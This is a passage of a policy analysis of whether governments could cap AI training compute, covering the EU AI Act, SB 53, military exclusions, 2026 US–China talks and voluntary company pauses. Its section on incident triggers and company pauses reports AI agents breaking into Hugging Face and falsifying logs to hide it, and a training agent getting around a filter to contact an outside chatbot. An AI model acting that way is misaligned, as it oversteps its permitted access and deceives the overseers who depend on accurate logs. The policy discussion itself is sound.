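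California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly the cost of one training run at MIRI's cap.

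| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Multiple of MIRI's main cap | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Is Llama 3.1 405B above it? | Yes | No | No |
| Largest run allowed | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |

These laws provide some useful preparation for a treaty because they specify which compute to count. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, and the preamble to the AI Act also includes compute used to generate training data. A company that sells a large model in Europe already has to estimate the model's training compute, which is the quantity a cap would limit.

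The EU threshold is also the level at which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. European legislators could therefore introduce licences without changing the number. Developers, who now only have to notify the Commission, would then have to wait for approval before they started training, and could be refused.

### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers work by any kind of organisation, including a private company that builds a system solely for an army. If someone later uses the system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to it from then on.

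That arrangement is workable for a law on products, because regulators can examine a product once it reaches the civilian market. A cap has to prevent the training itself, and a model trained for an army is just as capable as one trained for a civilian customer. If a treaty copied the European wording, a defence ministry could order a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from a commercial laboratory, and inspectors would have to ignore it even at a declared site.

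The inspectors would also be unable to account for the rest of the site's computation, because classified work would leave a gap between the declared work and the chips' total that the owner would not have to explain. If a tenth of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s did classified work, they could exceed MIRI's main cap within days. The inspectors could not tell whether the customer was really an army, since nothing in a general-purpose model's weights shows what it is for.

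The legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators in Brussels had little room to regulate it. A treaty between states would not have this limit. Yet the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, also excludes national defence, and it lets each party decide not to apply it to activities that protect its national security.

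The American rules make similar allowances. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and Biden's order left military AI to a separate memorandum. The laws are therefore no evidence that governments would put their own armed forces under a cap. They are also only weak evidence that governments would refuse, because nobody was asking them to accept anything like a cap in return for a rival doing the same.

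### An incident channel and a dialogue

The talks between the United States and China began modestly in May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to discuss safety protocols for AI, according to To Vima. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out.

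On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal did not cover chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made the talks easier to start, but it also removed the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in exchange for a limit on training.

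Four days later, as Xi visited Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced two results, according to a White House fact sheet cited by AFP in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The countries would set up the incident channel, and they established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the countries reached no formal agreement on AI.

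Trump then ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open American AI to China because the United States was leading by at least a year. That reluctance may be the bigger obstacle to a training cap, because under the MIRI draft even a president who wanted to slow down would have to let Chinese inspectors read American training code.

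China has shown no more public interest in a limit. At the September summit, Xi reportedly spoke about keeping AI under human control, which a government can support without agreeing to slow development. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim in all three of the year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was describing the whole US–China relationship, and a Taiwanese observer may be quick to suspect Beijing's motives, but the outcomes on AI fit his description.

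### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He did not promise a limit on training or a slowdown in American development.

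Exchanging test methods would help both governments recognise a dangerous model. It could also lead to shared standards, which a treaty would need if it allowed supervised training above some level. But the exchange would not show whether a Chinese or American laboratory was hiding a model, because each side could learn the other's methods without seeing its models.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the rule, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article also says that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control.

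The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

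The one limit on AI that the two leaders are known to have discussed therefore applies to armed forces, which the laws on training compute mostly do not cover. But it restricts only how armed forces use models, so they could still train any model they like. It would also be harder to verify than a training cap, because inspectors can count chips but could hardly tell whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

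The promise had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers many more decisions but is less precise, because "major military actions" can be read in many ways.

Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had favoured safety measures "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). A cap depends on definitions, such as what counts as one training run and at what precision to count an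 operation, and the two governments have yet to begin work on them.

### What would set off the alarm

Even the incident channel needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to judge the reports. The EU and California already collect such reports, but a hotline from Washington would depend on reports reaching the federal government.

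Triolo thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. VOA gives the recent example of nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal mainly with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the two governments would make fewer calls and fewer embarrassing disclosures, but the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified.

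Governments that wanted to shut down clusters together would need a channel like this to agree on a time and confirm that each had complied, but the channel would not oblige either to shut anything down. It might also fail when they most needed it, since Triolo expects its survival to depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. A government that reports an accident at its best laboratory gives its rival information about that laboratory's capabilities.

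### Companies that stopped alone

No government has yet ordered a pause in AI training, but companies have paused some of their own. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

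OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

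These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt valuable training when its managers are worried enough, but a coordinated shutdown would be a much harder test. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and no rival's inspectors were there to confirm that it had stopped. The August pauses were short and covered only parts of training. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of the one-year lead over China that Trump claims, or 8 per cent of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. A company that accepts such a delay to fix a fault in its own systems may still refuse to stop for years over a danger that everyone shares.

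In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is what one would expect from a company that thinks pausing alone would let a less careful rival move ahead. If other companies reason the same way, they might all accept a joint pause, provided that each could check on the others.

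*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could eventually confirm to its rivals that it had paused, much as resident inspectors would under a treaty.

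The second step is harder because one large company outside the arrangement could make the others reluctant to stay in it, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. American antitrust law may also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit production, and a joint pause could look like one. So the companies might need their government's help to stop together even within the United States. They would need it much more to bring in Chinese laboratories, none of which joined these pauses.

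### Could a shock change this?

Political opinion on AI shifted in the autumn of 2026. Within eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to announcing joint guardrails. In the same period, outages hit banks, airlines and federal agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes them to patches for flaws found by AI. Officials said they saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Voters from both parties also turned against unrestricted data centre construction, and the Democrats won control of Congress from January.

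If disruption on that scale could produce a promise of guardrails, a disaster might produce much more. Some politicians already want to go further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which is an encouraging precedent. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and a training cap is more like that agreement than like a hotline.

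It is also uncertain how much Trump has changed his mind. KJZZ notes that he announced the guardrails while under pressure over the outages, which doesn't show that the outages persuaded him. According to VOA, he has declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the summit he said he was open to reasonable rules as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would surely not meet that condition.

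On a pessimistic reading, the rivalry itself rules out a cap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each country therefore has a reason to keep going. Frudd quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", and a leader who values winning that highly will accept a considerable risk of losing control to win.

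The evidence from 2026 suggests the pessimists are right about the near future. The US and China have accepted ways to talk about accidents but have said nothing publicly about accepting limits on training. That could change quickly, since few people in September expected Trump to promise any guardrails. But with today's tools, a cap would require governments to let in intrusive inspectors and switch off many chips, which they would accept only if they were very frightened.

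A disaster might also frighten a government into racing harder. Both countries would have reason to stop if people saw the disaster as an accident that could have happened in any laboratory. But if people blamed the rival's AI, the natural response would be to build better defences, probably with more capable models. Bessent already blames recent cyberattacks on Chinese models and argues that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead.
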